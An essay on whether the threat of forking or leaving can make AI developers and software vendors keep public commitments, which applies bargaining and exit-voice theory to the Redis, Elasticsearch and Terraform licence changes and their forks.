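# Can the threat to fork or leave make AI developers keep their public commitments?

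## How the ability to leave could make a promise binding

AI developers often make public commitments, or pledges, about what they will or will not do in future. A developer may pledge to publish its models for anyone to download, to hold back a system that fails certain safety tests, or to keep a nonprofit board in control of the business. Most such statements appear in blog posts, policy documents and interviews. They usually give outsiders no contract to enforce, and the developer can rewrite them when it likes.

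The benefits of a pledge tend to come early and the drawbacks late. A promise to keep software open attracts programmers who improve it for free and firms that build products on it. A safety policy reassures employees and customers. Once these people are involved, the developer already has much of what the pledge could bring, and it may gain more by dropping the pledge than by keeping it. Software companies faced this incentive before AI developers did. Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, counts about 18 projects that their vendors have moved since 2018 from open source licences, which let anyone use, change and share the code, to more restrictive terms. Foster quotes the computer scientist Dirk Riehle's explanation that vendors do this when goodwill matters less to them than it did, typically because the product has matured and the investors want their return.

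A reversal occurs when a developer openly withdraws, weakens or breaks its own pledge. Laws and contracts can make a reversal harmful to the developer, and so can contributors, staff, business partners, hosting platforms or users who leave because of it. A pledge is binding when breaking it would harm the developer more than keeping it. The question is how often those who can leave are able to do enough harm to make a pledge binding.

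### Credible commitment

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) gave the classic account of how to make a promise or a threat believable. He argued that the power to constrain other people often depends on the power to bind oneself. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. If he only announces a limit of $16,000, the seller won't believe him, because the seller knows he would rather pay more than lose the house. Now suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who sees the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

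Textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's privileges. Schelling treats this right as the power to make a promise, because no one would lend money to a company that no one could sue. A developer's pledge is weaker when it publishes a policy that it alone can amend, because it has kept the freedom to change it.

The wording of a promise also affects how binding it is. If a party agrees to do something "as much as possible", nobody can measure whether it complied. Schelling recommends tying the bargain to something observable instead, even if that is not quite what the parties care about. A party that wants to back out can also reinterpret a vague commitment and claim to have kept it. It is easy to check whether a developer has released software under a named licence, but if the developer only pledged to act responsibly, people who might leave over a breach will first have to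 agree that there was one.

Parties often keep an agreement that courts will not enforce because each expects to lose more in future business than it would gain by cheating once. A developer's future business depends on people who can leave, so the prospect of losing them could give it a similar reason to keep its promises.

The economist Oliver Williamson (1983) argued in *Credible Commitments* that credible commitments and credible threats both appear mainly alongside irreversible, specialised investments. The "hostages" in the paper's subtitle are things of value that one side places at risk to support an exchange. Both sides of the AI business have investments of the kind Williamson described, and the side with less to lose from a break can press the other. A firm that has spent a year building its product around one developer's model would lose much of that work by moving. Such losses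 from changing to an alternative are called switching costs. A developer that relies on unpaid contributors, or on a small group of researchers it could not replace, would also lose if they left.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the usual terms for these situations in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who dislike what an organisation is doing can leave, which he called exit, or stay and protest, which he called voice. He used loyalty to mean the attachment that leads some people to stay and protest when they could leave. People exit from an AI developer when they stop working for, supplying or funding it, or stop contributing to, hosting or using its product.

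Hirschman thought that easy exit could weaken voice. The parents who care most about the quality of a public school are the most likely to press for improvements, but they are also the most likely to move their children to a private school when it declines. School officials may then welcome the drop in criticism. Similarly, a company could face less internal criticism after its most safety-minded engineers resign over a weakened safety policy.

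*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns the framework into a game between a government and a citizen. The government has just taken a benefit worth 1 from the citizen. She can leave and receive an exit payoff E, accept the loss and receive 0, or protest, which lowers her payoff by c. If she protests, the government either returns the benefit or ignores her. If it ignores her, she decides again whether to leave or stay. The government values her staying at L.

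The game is solved backwards, starting with the citizen's final choice. If her protest has failed, she will leave only if E is greater than 0. If she will leave, the government gets 1 by keeping the benefit and L by returning it, so it gives way only if L is greater than 1. Protest works only when both conditions hold. Clark, Golder and Golder stress that a credible exit is necessary but not sufficient for influence, because a citizen with excellent prospects abroad still gets nothing by protesting to a government that does not depend on her.

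Hirschman's worry about easy exit follows from the same algebra. A successful protest leaves the citizen with 1 − c. Suppose c is 0.2 and the government would give way to a protest. A citizen whose exit payoff is 0.5 will protest, because success brings 0.8, but one whose exit payoff is 0.9 will leave. The people best placed to force a concession may therefore leave without asking for one. Clark, Golder and Golder use this to explain why wealthy parents who could have made a public school reform choose a private school instead. An earlier model, in Gehlbach (2006), *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, treats exit as a costly step that an organisation's leaders can prevent by choosing a suitable policy. In that model, voice gives the members a share of what everyone saves when nobody leaves.

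A fair objection is that both models assume the discontented have already organised, when people sometimes organise precisely because they have no way out. Protests have often followed rises in the price of petrol, which most people cannot do without. Neighbours and colleagues who expect to stay also build the ties that make joint action possible. If so, voice may be weakest when leaving is moderately difficult, because the critics leave but too few others can easily follow to worry the leadership. The objection has more force for a developer's employees, who know one another, than for millions of scattered users.

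### Forks and the licences that permit them

Someone who leaves a software project can often take a copy along, unlike someone who leaves a school or a country. A fork is a separate project started from a copy of existing code or model weights, with its own maintainers and direction. Foster distinguishes these "hard forks" from the everyday copies that programmers make on the code-hosting site GitHub to propose changes to the original. A hard fork is hostile. David Wheeler, whom Foster quotes, likens it to a vote of no confidence or a strike call, because its organisers are asking other developers to abandon the existing leadership.

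A fork can also end the original project. In 2004 the creator of XFree86, a program that draws windows and graphics on the screen, moved it to a licence incompatible with the GPL, the best-known licence that requires sharing. Dissenters started a fork, X.org. The companies and programmers who used and developed XFree86 endorsed the fork, and XFree86 was eventually abandoned.

This is legally possible because an open source licence attaches to the version published under it. The Apache 2.0 licence, for instance, grants its copyright permissions perpetually and irrevocably. The owner can release future versions under different terms, which is known as relicensing, but anyone may continue from the last open version. To relicense, the owner needs control over the project's decisions, Foster points out, and it needs the legal rights. It may hold those rights through a contributor licence agreement,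 a contract in which contributors give a project's owner rights in their code, often including the right to relicense it.

The effect of a contributor licence agreement depends on the project's licence. Under a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0, anyone, including the owner, can already build a closed product from the code. A copyleft licence such as the AGPL requires modified versions to be shared on the same terms. If hundreds of contributors each keep the copyright in their own part of a copyleft project, no company can close it without permission from all of them, which is what protects the Linux kernel. With a contributor licence agreement, the owner can close the project while everyone else must still follow the copyleft terms. *Clouds, Code, and Control*, Foster's article, lists these agreements among the warning signs for people choosing which projects to contribute to, and notes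 that projects run by neutral foundations are much less likely to change terms on their contributors.

Owners who relicense usually choose a source-available licence, which lets people read the code but restricts how they use it, commonly by forbidding rivals to sell the software as a service. Such a licence does not meet the Open Source Initiative's Open Source Definition. Because competitors cannot freely build a rival product on the relicensed code, a fork has to start from an earlier version.

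An AI model has open weights when its developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine its output, for download. The training data usually stay private. Nobody can recall downloaded copies, and their holders can keep running and adapting the model as far as its licence allows. But they have no right to the developer's next model, so forking a model protects them less than forking code does.

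A legal right to fork may still be expensive to use. *The exploitation paradox in open source* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports a talk in which Richard Fontana said that people repeatedly find loopholes in open source arrangements, and argued for looking beyond licences to keep software free. A blog post, *begun the fork war has*, endorses the writer Gabriel Anhaia's harsher view that forks now start legal fights lasting years, which the richer side wins by wearing the other down. Anhaia's evidence is a handful of quite different disputes from a single year. But the prospect of even a weak lawsuit adds to the cost of switching for any firm thinking of joining a fork.

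### Three conditions for a pledge to hold

Put together, these ideas give a test for whether the threat of exit can protect a pledge.

1. Leaving has to be credible. The value of the alternative outside, minus the switching cost, must exceed the value of staying after the reversal.
2. The expected loss has to exceed the gain. If p is the developer's estimate of the probability that people will leave, L is what it would lose if they did, and G is what it would gain from the reversal, the pledge holds when p × L > G.
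3. The developer has to learn of the threat before it decides.

Whether a threat to leave is credible depends on how leaving compares with staying *after* the developer reverses its commitment, so even a mediocre alternative is enough if the reversal makes staying worse. Schelling distinguishes threatening to do what one would want to do anyway from threatening to do something that would hurt both sides and that one would rather not carry out. A firm that would be better off with a fork is making the first kind of threat and only has to tell the developer. A firm that would be worse off is bluffing, unless it has staked its reputation on following through or signed something that changes its incentives.

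The comparison of loss and gain restates Clark, Golder and Golder's finding that a government gives way only to people it depends on, but adds uncertainty. In their game, the government knows what the citizen will do. A real developer has to guess and acts on that guess, so even a sincere threat fails if the managers do not believe it. The developer also has to guess the gain, G. Foster cites a review by Stephens, of the analyst firm RedMonk, which looked closely at several vendors that had relicensed and found no evidence that the change had affected their financial results, so some companies may have broken a promise without getting the gain they expected.

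The developer's loss, L, depends on who leaves. If a company's own employees write nearly all the code, it loses little when outside contributors leave, so a serious loss has to come from customers leaving.

Schelling observes that the best defence against a threat is to act before anyone makes it. A developer that announces a new licence on the day it takes effect doesn't have to weigh a threat to leave before making the change. People may leave afterwards, and the company may regret the change, but it will already have broken its pledge.

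Suppose a company has promised to keep its software open, and breaking the promise would bring in another 30 million dollars a year, so G is 30. The customers and partners who object bring the company business worth 100 million a year, but most of them have no good alternative. Only those who account for 20% of that business would be better off leaving, so L is 20. Even if the company is certain that all of them will leave, it would lose 20 million a year and gain 30 million, so it breaks the promise.

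If somebody prepares a working fork, moving becomes easier, the alternative improves, and the share that would gain by leaving rises to 50%. L is now 50, and the pledge holds if p × 50 > 30, or p > 0.6. A company that puts the chance of departure at one half expects to lose 25, which is less than 30, so it breaks the pledge. The fork can therefore make the pledge hold, but only if the managers think departure is likely enough.

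The example covers a single year, but the result can depend on how long the gains and losses last. Over five years, the reversal would bring in 150 million. If the people who left return after one year, the company loses only 50 million, and no value of p would make the pledge binding. The gains and losses can also change as a company grows. In Riehle's account of maturing products, goodwill becomes less valuable and the pressure for profit rises, so L falls and G rises. A pledge that was binding when the developer made it may therefore stop being binding, even if no one has changed their mind about it.

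A developer can also reverse a commitment gradually. If each amendment to a policy is small, almost everybody is better off staying than leaving at every step, although few would have accepted the whole change at once. Schelling saw that someone threatened with a single large retaliation could act in increments, so that no one step was dramatic enough to trigger it. He suggested dividing the punishment too. A partner could withhold one contribution or delay one contract for each small retreat, which is more believable than a vow to leave completely over a small amendment.

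### Why people who want to leave may stay

In the example so far, each objector decides alone whether to leave. But for most forks and walkouts, the value of leaving depends on how many others leave. A fork with three maintainers will soon fall behind on security fixes, while a fork that the whole community joins may be better than the original.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a project has 100 contributors. The fork is worth one unit to each member for every ten people who join it, each person who moves loses 2 units, and staying with the original after the reversal is worth 3. If n people join, leaving is better when n/10 − 2 > 3, so a contributor should leave only if they expect more than 50 people, including themselves, to join. If all 100 left together, each would have 8 units instead of 3, but all 100 may stay because each correctly expects the others to stay.

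This is a coordination problem, and the developer knows it as well as the contributors do. Loud protest on a forum is weak evidence that anyone will move, so p stays low. Evidence that people will move together raises it. Signatures on a public letter help, particularly if each signatory promises to leave only once a stated number have signed, since nobody then risks going alone. A neutral foundation that agrees to host the fork also helps, because those who join need not trust a new corporate owner. In the three pairs of projects that Foster compared, the forks drew on a wider range of organisations than the originals, especially where a foundation ran them.

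The simplest solution is a participant so large that the others will follow it. Foster (2025) writes in *The Shifting Power Dynamics in Open Source* that forks shift power back towards maintainers and contributors, but that these often include large cloud companies that pay employees to work on the new project. A cloud company with thousands of customers using the software can make a fork viable almost by itself. It will do so for its own reasons, however, so the pledge it preserves will be the one that matters to its business.

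### Deterrence and restoration

A threat to leave can protect a pledge before or after a developer reverses it. In deterrence, the threat stops the developer from reversing the pledge. In restoration, people leave or threaten to leave after the reversal, and the developer brings back all or part of what it had promised.

Deterrence is the better result, but it is much harder to observe. A kept pledge looks the same whether the developer feared an exodus or never considered breaking it. Clark, Golder and Golder raise a similar problem about countries where citizens are silent, since that silence doesn't show that the government could manage without them. The most convincing evidence of deterrence comes from a developer that announced or planned a reversal, received a threat, and changed course before the reversal took effect.

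The calculation is different for restoring a commitment, because people who have left would face the switching cost again if they came back. If the invented company went ahead and lost the 50 million, restoring the open licence would mean giving up the 30 million it gained. If every departed customer would return, the company would recover the full 50 million and come out ahead. If only half would, it would recover 25 million, less than it gave up, and would restore the licence only if doing so also kept others from leaving. A strong fork can therefore make restoration less likely, since the happier people are with the fork, the less the original owner can win back. Even so, the owners of Elasticsearch and Redis, two widely used data systems, both returned to an open licence after others had forked their projects.

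## Elasticsearch and Redis: forks that brought back an open licence

Redis is a database that keeps its data in a computer's main memory, which makes it much faster than one that reads from disk. Websites use it for data they need constantly, such as login sessions. Salvatore Sanfilippo created it in 2009, and it carried the BSD licence, which is permissive like Apache 2.0. According to Valkey's *Documentation*, a history from the people who later forked Redis, the company now called Redis began in 2011 as Garantia Data, a start-up that sold database services based on Redis. It renamed itself Redis Labs in 2014, hired Sanfilippo in 2015, and by 2021 owned the Redis name and logo.

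### The promise of 2018

In August 2018 Redis Labs changed the licence on some add-ons it had written for Redis, so that rivals could no longer sell them. Some people concluded that Redis itself had stopped being open source. Redis (2018) replied in a blog post on 22 August that the licence of the core project "is BSD and will always remain BSD". Yiftach Shoolman, the company's co-founder and chief technology officer, repeated the promise on the forum Hacker News. Sanfilippo wrote on his blog, antirez, that Redis "is, and will remain, BSD licensed".

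The promise was well worded by Schelling's standard, since it named a licence and had no end date. But the company staked nothing on it, and because BSD is permissive, the company could put later versions under stricter terms without its contributors' consent.

In the same post, the company explained that it had stopped using the AGPL, a copyleft licence, for its add-ons because cloud providers could still build paid services on AGPL code and some large firms forbade their developers to use it. Seven years later, the company chose the AGPL for Redis itself.

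Sanfilippo stepped down in 2020. Two Redis Labs engineers took over and formed a core team of five that included two outsiders, Zhao Zhao of Alibaba and Madelyn Olson of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The outsiders had limited influence. Olson later recalled private meetings in which the company often simply told the team what it had decided, and she or Zhao then had to tell the community.

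### The change of March 2024

The promise lasted five years and seven months, until Redis (2024) announced on 20 March 2024 that users of version 7.4 and later would have to choose between two source-available licences. The company's own RSALv2 forbids anyone to sell the software or offer it to others as a managed service. The SSPL, which comes from the database company MongoDB, permits such a service but requires the provider to publish the code of everything it uses to run it, including the monitoring and backup tools.

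The company blamed the cloud providers, arguing that it was paying for most of the development while most commercial sales went through the largest cloud companies. Cloud providers would now need an agreement with Redis to offer new versions, an arrangement that a Microsoft executive endorsed. People who ran Redis for their own purposes could continue as before. The company admitted that Redis was no longer open source, but none of the 24 questions and answers it published addressed the 2018 promise. The Stack's *Big money lines up behind a Redis fork* reported that the company had raised $356 million and that many observers expected it to go public soon. This fits Riehle's account of mature vendors whose investors want their return.

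The new licences applied from the day of the announcement, so outsiders had no chance to make threats beforehand. Olson told a conference a year later that the change was "very unexpected". DevClass' *One year ago Redis changed its license* reports that she learned she was no longer a maintainer when the company deleted her from the project's governance page. Even without a threat, the managers had reason to expect a fork, because AWS had already forked Elasticsearch after a similar change in 2021.

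### Valkey

Eight days after the change, the Linux Foundation (2024), a nonprofit that hosts open source projects, announced a fork called Valkey. It started from Redis 7.2.4 and kept the BSD licence. Its six founding contributors came from Alibaba, Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Huawei and Tencent, and AWS, Google Cloud, Oracle, Ericsson and Snap publicly supported it. RedMonk's *The Post-Valkey World*, written about five months later, found no obvious precedent for a fork of this size forming so quickly with such backers, since legal approvals and choosing a name usually take far longer.

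The cloud companies acted quickly because they sold Redis. AWS runs two database services, ElastiCache and MemoryDB, built on the open source code, and it admitted to a "large business interest" in Valkey's success. Olson had also spent about two years getting encrypted connections into Redis, and had persuaded her managers at Amazon to let her work on it full time. After the licence change, AWS could pay a competitor for permission to sell new versions, or share the cost of maintaining code that its engineers already knew. In Schelling's terms, AWS would have wanted to fork anyway, so a threat to fork would have been easy to believe.

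Valkey also avoided the usual coordination problem. Several of the largest users committed to it from the first day, and it had a neutral host, so nobody had to wonder whether others would follow. Linuxiac's *Redict Redis Fork Shuts Down as Valkey Gains Ground* (2026) reports that another fork, Redict, is closing because it never established a sustainable community, and that Valkey's success contributed to the decision.

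### Elasticsearch and OpenSearch

Elasticsearch is a search engine that companies run on their own data, such as product catalogues or server logs. In February 2021 its owner, Elastic, replaced the permissive Apache 2.0 licence with a choice between the SSPL and the company's own Elastic License. Elastic announced the change under the title "Doubling Down on Open", which Foster calls misleading. Its stated reason was again that Amazon sold Elasticsearch as a hosted service in competition with Elastic's own.

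AWS launched a fork, OpenSearch, in April 2021. Elastic then made it harder to switch by changing its client libraries, the code other programs use to connect to the search engine, so that they no longer worked with OpenSearch. The OpenSearch project had to commit to new libraries of its own. *Developers burned by Elasticsearch license change aren't going back*, a post on the blog of the software security firm Socket, argues that Elastic's change drove more people to the fork.

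OpenSearch gained substantial use, but by 2024 RedMonk judged that it had done little to weaken Elasticsearch's position. None of Amazon's big cloud rivals had joined the project. A corporate buyer therefore had to choose between Elastic, a $12 billion company that worked on little besides Elasticsearch, and AWS, which had hundreds of other projects. Valkey's buyers could expect support from several large clouds, and Redis was a smaller company than Elastic.

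### How much work left with the contributors

Foster's 2024 study measured who wrote the code before and after these changes, using commits (single recorded changes to a project's code) and the number of lines each commit added or deleted. Foster took the commits from each project's main GitHub repository and identified each author's employer from GitHub profiles and email addresses, then from LinkedIn, web searches and conversations with project members. That last step is slow, so the study only classifies regular contributors, meaning people with at least ten commits in a period for Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, and at least five for Redis and Valkey.

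| Project and period | Regular contributors | Share of all commits | Share of lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redis, year before the change: employees | 6 | 28% | 80% |
| Redis, year before the change: outsiders | 12 | 54% | 12% |
| Redis, six months after: employees | 7 | 74% | 75% |
| Redis, six months after: outsiders | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Elasticsearch, year before the change: employees | 67 | 92% | 96% |
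| Elasticsearch, year before the change: outsiders | 3 | 1% | under 1% |
| Elasticsearch, year after: employees | 65 | 91% | 96% |
| Elasticsearch, year after: outsiders | 2 | 1% | under 1% |
| Elasticsearch, year to August 2024: employees | 99 | 95% | 95% |
| Elasticsearch, year to August 2024: outsiders | 1 | under 1% | under 1% |

The shares do not add up to 100% because people below the threshold made the remaining commits.

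Redis lost all of its regular outside contributors. A few made one to three more commits soon after the licence change, probably to finish work in progress, and then stopped. It is less clear how much the company lost, because the outsiders had made more than half of the commits but written only 12% of the new lines. Neither number measures effort well, since a commit may only fix a typo, and a handful of very large commits had inflated the employees' line count. Still, losing twelve people who knew the code well and were paid by other companies was a considerable loss for a project with six regular contributors of its own.

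Most of them continued their work in the fork, Valkey. In its first six months, Valkey had 29 regular contributors from ten companies, and 18 of them had worked on Redis before.

Elastic had almost no outside contributors to lose. Its own staff wrote about 95% of the code throughout, much as HashiCorp's staff did for Terraform, the third project in the study. OpenSearch began with few people who knew the code. Only nine people who contributed to Elasticsearch in the year before the licence change later worked on the fork, and five of them were Amazon employees. In the fork's first year, seven Amazon employees wrote 80% of the lines added. In the year to September 2024, when Amazon handed the project to the Linux Foundation, Amazon's regular contributors wrote 63%.

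The study covers only three pairs of projects. It leaves out planning, answering questions and everything else that doesn't produce a commit, and it has no data on users. The five-commit threshold is also harder to meet in six months than in a year, although this hardly matters for Redis, where the people concerned had stopped committing. The data end in September 2024, before Redis went back to an open licence and only weeks after Elastic did, which is a more serious limit here.

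### Two returns to open source

On 29 August 2024 Elastic announced that it would offer Elasticsearch under the AGPL, alongside the existing SSPL and Elastic License. Shay Banon, who created Elasticsearch, denied that the company was correcting a mistake. Writing for Elastic, Banon said the company had changed the licence in 2021 knowing that a fork would follow, and "while it was painful, it worked". According to Banon, customers no longer confused Amazon's product with Elastic's, Amazon had committed itself to OpenSearch, and relations between the two companies were better than ever. Banon said enough time had passed for Elastic to "feel safe" as an open source project again.

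In his post, Banon tried to answer some critics in advance, including those who would say that Elastic was backtracking or that its business was doing badly. Socket reported that some developers did not intend to come back, but it did so only a week after the announcement, too early to know whether they would stay away. Amanda Brock, who heads the open source organisation OpenUK, welcomed Elastic's return to open source in ITPro's *Elastic returns to open source but can it regain the community's trust*.

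Redis took a similar route, with Sanfilippo's help. He rejoined the company in late 2024 as a developer evangelist, a job speaking to and for the programmers who use a product. Willison's *From where I left* quotes a passage in which he says that one of his reasons was that he had watched the Redis community fragment. He did not come back to undo the licence change. In December he wrote on antirez that he had no "huge issues" with it and doubted that it was the real cause of the break with the community. He also disclosed that he held stock options in the company.

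He soon began to argue for the AGPL, and found that colleagues had been discussing it since before the 2024 licence change and that many had always preferred it to the SSPL. On the day Redis returned to an open licence, he argued in a post on antirez that the SSPL had failed in practice because neither the Open Source Initiative nor programmers generally accepted it as open. He had also written a new feature, vector sets, which finds items similar to a given one, and badly wanted to release it as open source. He wrote that he could not take credit for the decision but hoped he had contributed a little.

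Redis 8 came out on 1 May 2025 with the AGPL as a third licence option. The explanation from Redis's chief executive, Trollope, resembled Banon's. In *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license*, Trollope (2025) wrote that the move to the SSPL "achieved our goal—AWS and Google now maintain their own fork", but that it had hurt the company's relationship with the Redis community.

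### Did the forks cause the returns?

The forks did not deter either licence change, and both main accounts suggest why. If Banon and Trollope are right, the owners wanted the cloud companies to leave. AWS was the user best able to fork either project, but it was also the competitor both owners were trying to get rid of. Its departure would then benefit the owners, so the threat of it could not deter them. They would lose only if outside contributors, or customers who preferred an open licence, left with AWS.

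Both executives had an obvious interest in saying that they had planned the outcome. In March 2024 Redis was offering the cloud companies licence agreements, which suggests that it hoped some of them would stay and pay. Later that year its marketing chief, Keith Messick, described the change as "clawing back" a little of what Amazon and Google earned from the software, according to ITPro's *Redis insists license changes were the “only way to compete with Amazon and Google”*. Neither the offer nor Messick's description suggests that a successful fork was the goal. Banon's account has better support. OpenSearch had done Elastic limited damage by 2024, and Elastic had hardly any outside contributors to win back, so it was under little pressure to retreat.

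The forks could still have caused the returns to an open licence by making the restrictions less useful. Once Amazon sold OpenSearch and Valkey, stopping it from selling Elasticsearch and new versions of Redis gave their owners very little protection. This would explain why Redis rejected the AGPL in 2018 as no defence against cloud providers but accepted it in 2025. The AGPL still let providers sell the software, but the biggest ones had invested in alternatives. In terms of the earlier calculation, the fork lowered the gain from the reversal, so the company lost little by undoing part of it.

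The people who had left probably also put pressure on Redis. The company had lost every regular outside contributor, and Trollope acknowledged the damage to its relations with the community. In a 2024 survey by Percona, a database services company, 70% of respondents who used Redis were considering alternatives, and three quarters of those surveyed had adopted, were testing or were considering Valkey. But Percona sells support for Valkey, and respondents who were only considering a switch may never have switched. Messick said that revenue growth had reached a record since the change. Outsiders could not check this because Redis was a private company, but it doesn't seem that lost sales forced it to return to an open licence.

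Some of the pressure had nothing to do with Valkey. The Open Source Initiative would have refused to approve the SSPL in any case. The maintainers of Linux distributions, the software collections from which many users install Redis, also reacted quickly. LWN's *Redis is no longer free software* (2024) noted that Fedora was already looking at removing Redis. But maintainers can drop a popular program far more easily when they have a replacement that works the same way, and Valkey was one.

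The timing offers a little more evidence, though weak, that losing contributors hastens a return to an open licence. Redis lost its contributors and returned after about 13 months, while Elastic, which had none to lose, took three and a half years. But these are only two cases, and Redis had the advantage of watching Elastic go first. Most likely, Valkey brought the Redis decision forward, partly through Sanfilippo's worry about a divided community, and OpenSearch mostly made Elastic's decision safe.

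### What came back

The 2018 promise was to keep the BSD licence, so it remains broken. BSD gave Amazon, a start-up and Redis itself the same rights in the code. Under the AGPL, Redis has more rights than the others because it can also sell the code on commercial terms. Since March 2024 the company has accepted outside code only from people who sign a contributor licence agreement, and it needs broad rights in that code to offer it under three licences. It could therefore drop the AGPL from future versions as easily as it dropped BSD.

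Riehle (2025), in *Re-relicensing to open source explained*, is unenthusiastic about both returns. Riehle calls the arrangement triple licensing: a commercial licence earns the money, a licence that forbids competition lets ordinary users adopt the product freely, and a strong copyleft licence brings some goodwill. The arrangement suits mature vendors whose communities have already forked the code. Riehle thinks the copyleft licence adds nothing beyond goodwill, because few companies will collaborate on strongly copyleft code that one vendor controls. Percona's founder, Vadim Tkachenko, made a similar criticism in The Stack's *Redis reverts to open-source*, calling the return largely a marketing manoeuvre and pointing out that many organisations ban AGPL software. Brock, who had welcomed Elastic's return, told The Stack that she was growing tired of companies that leave open source and come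 back, and wondered how long Redis would stay.

The return to an open licence mattered a lot to some developers. The programmer Simon Willison had called the 2024 licence change a betrayal of earlier volunteers. In *Redis is open source again*, Willison (2025) wrote that he was "absolutely thrilled" and planned to try vector sets, which the old licence would have discouraged him from doing. Such developers wanted a licence they recognised and trusted, and the AGPL gave them that. They had never needed the right to sell Redis as a service.

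The large outside contributors have mostly stayed with the fork, Valkey. RedMonk's *Two Years of Valkey* (2026) found in April 2026 that Valkey had kept a slightly higher commit rate than Redis in all but two months of 2025. Valkey also usually had more active contributors, though the gap was always fewer than ten. The projects differed more clearly in who employed their contributors. Amazon had 30 people contributing to Valkey, and Aiven, Alibaba, ByteDance and Google had at least three each. Redis employees dominated work on Redis, while many outsiders each contributed a little. Redis's founder, Sanfilippo, was again one of its main programmers, but nothing in RedMonk's figures suggests that the companies that left in 2024 have returned.

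Other counts favour Valkey more strongly but should be read with care. AWS's *Valkey turns two* says the fork is developing roughly twice as fast as Redis, based on active contributors and merged pull requests (proposed changes that a project has accepted). A merged pull request can contain one commit or fifty, which may be why RedMonk found a much smaller gap. Contributor counts also differ. AWS gives more than 225 over two years, while Valkey gives 346 for 2025 alone because it includes people who only reported a problem. In October 2026 the project announced its busiest quarter yet for contributions, and Pham (2026), in *ValkeyConf 2026*, attributes part of the faster flow of new code to AI-assisted programming. Higher numbers may therefore no longer mean that more people have joined.

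Nobody has published a good comparison of how many people use Redis and Valkey. AWS reports more than 100 million downloads of Valkey's packaged image, but automated systems fetch such images repeatedly, and Redis had passed a billion downloads before Valkey existed. AWS also says that tens of thousands of its ElastiCache customers have moved hundreds of thousands of clusters, or groups of servers, from Redis to Valkey. Linuxiac's *US Government's Cloud.gov Drops Redis in Favor of Valkey* (2026) reports that the Cloud.gov platform has told its ElastiCache users to migrate by 15 January 2027.

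These numbers overstate what Redis lost. ElastiCache customers were already paying Amazon for a Redis service, so when they switched to Valkey, Redis lost potential customers but no subscriptions. Many other people never switched. The day after the return, Sanfilippo read the comments and reported on antirez (2025) that some users had stayed with Redis throughout and did not care about the licence. He thought others would not notice if their system installed Valkey when they asked for Redis, since the basic commands are the same.

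Valkey may have affected other software owners more than it affected Redis. RedMonk wrote in 2024 that companies had become used to relicensing with only some angry posts and a few weeks of bad headlines, and that investors now also had to consider the possibility of a serious fork. It said it knew of at least one case, which it did not name, where interest in Valkey had helped reverse a seemingly settled licensing-related decision.

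## Terraform and MongoDB: vendors that did not give way

The fork of Terraform began with an open ultimatum, so it tests a threat to leave more directly than the forks of Elasticsearch and Redis do. Terraform is a program that sets up servers, networks and databases on Amazon's cloud or another provider's, following descriptions that engineers write in text files. Its owner, HashiCorp, released it in 2014 under the Mozilla Public License (MPL), an open source licence that requires people to share their changes to the licensed files but lets them combine those files with closed code. Other firms, including Spacelift, env0 and Scalr, built paid services around it.

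### HashiCorp's licence change

On 10 August 2023 HashiCorp announced that all future releases of its products would use the Business Source License (BSL), a source-available licence that the database company MariaDB developed in 2013. It complained of vendors who used open source work "for their own commercial goals, without providing material contributions back". Elastic and Redis gave much the same reason for their licence changes. *Freeriding and Rebellion* (2026), a study of all three cases by Foster and Matt Germonprez, finds that the companies used accusations of freeriding to justify changing a project's rules unilaterally and in one step.

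Most people kept the rights they used, because anyone could still run, modify and redistribute Terraform, commercially or not, except in a product that competed with HashiCorp. Competitors lost access to all future releases, including bug fixes and security patches. HashiCorp's *Business Source License* defines a competing product as a paid one that "significantly overlaps" with what HashiCorp sells. Edge (2023), in *HashiCorp, Terraform, and OpenTF*, presumed that the company left this wording vague on purpose so that it could reinterpret it later. Each release switches to the MPL after four years, so the first versions under this license will become open source in the second half of 2027 at the earliest, when few people will still want them.

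According to Edge, the introduction to HashiCorp's contributor licence agreement used to promise that the agreement would "ensure that our projects remain licensed under Free and Open Source licenses". The new introduction refers to "source code-available licenses" instead. The introduction was never binding, and the legal terms, which were the same in both versions, let HashiCorp release contributions under any licence it liked.

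### The ultimatum

About a week after the change, a group of companies and individuals who relied on Terraform published a manifesto. The group, first called OpenTF and later OpenTofu, asked HashiCorp to "switch Terraform back to an open-source license" and to commit to keeping it open forever. If HashiCorp refused, the group said it would fork the last MPL version and put the fork in a foundation.

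HashiCorp had good reason to believe the threat to fork. The new licence cut its competitors off from future versions, so they would need a fork if the threat failed. On the OpenTofu website, two of these competitors, Spacelift and env0, each promised to pay for five full-time engineers for at least five years, and a third, Scalr, promised three. More than ten engineers began work before HashiCorp's deadline passed. OpenTofu explained that if HashiCorp backed down, at most a week's work would be wasted.

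Asking for an open licence was easier than asking for a guarantee that it would last. The manifesto called for another pledge that nobody could enforce. Edge pointed out that HashiCorp could promise never to change the licence again, but its stockholders might object and a new owner could ignore the promise.

Supporters signed quickly. OpenTofu claimed when it announced the fork that over 100 companies and 400 individuals had signed. Foster gives more than 1,000 individuals for the same date, which looks too high because a later version of the OpenTofu site lists only 719.

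The current version of the OpenTofu manifesto says that HashiCorp had not responded by 25 August, and the group announced the fork that day. On 20 September the Linux Foundation (2023) announced that it had taken on the project. By then HashiCorp could no longer stop the fork by giving in. When TechTarget asked Scalr's chief executive, Sebastian Stadil, whether it was too late for HashiCorp to reverse its decision, he replied that he would love to see the company join OpenTofu (*Linux Foundation ups ante on HashiCorp, hosts Terraform fork*).

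HashiCorp's leaders defended the change without negotiating over it. At the time of the announcement, co-founder and chief technology officer Armon Dadgar told Runtime in *HashiCorp closes a door* that he did not think asking rivals politely would change their behaviour. On 31 August, according to Insider Monkey's *HashiCorp, Inc. (NASDAQ:HCP) Q2 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*, he said that the new licence had practically no effect on customers, partners or "99-plus percent of the user community", and that it was aimed at a handful of companies cloning HashiCorp's products.

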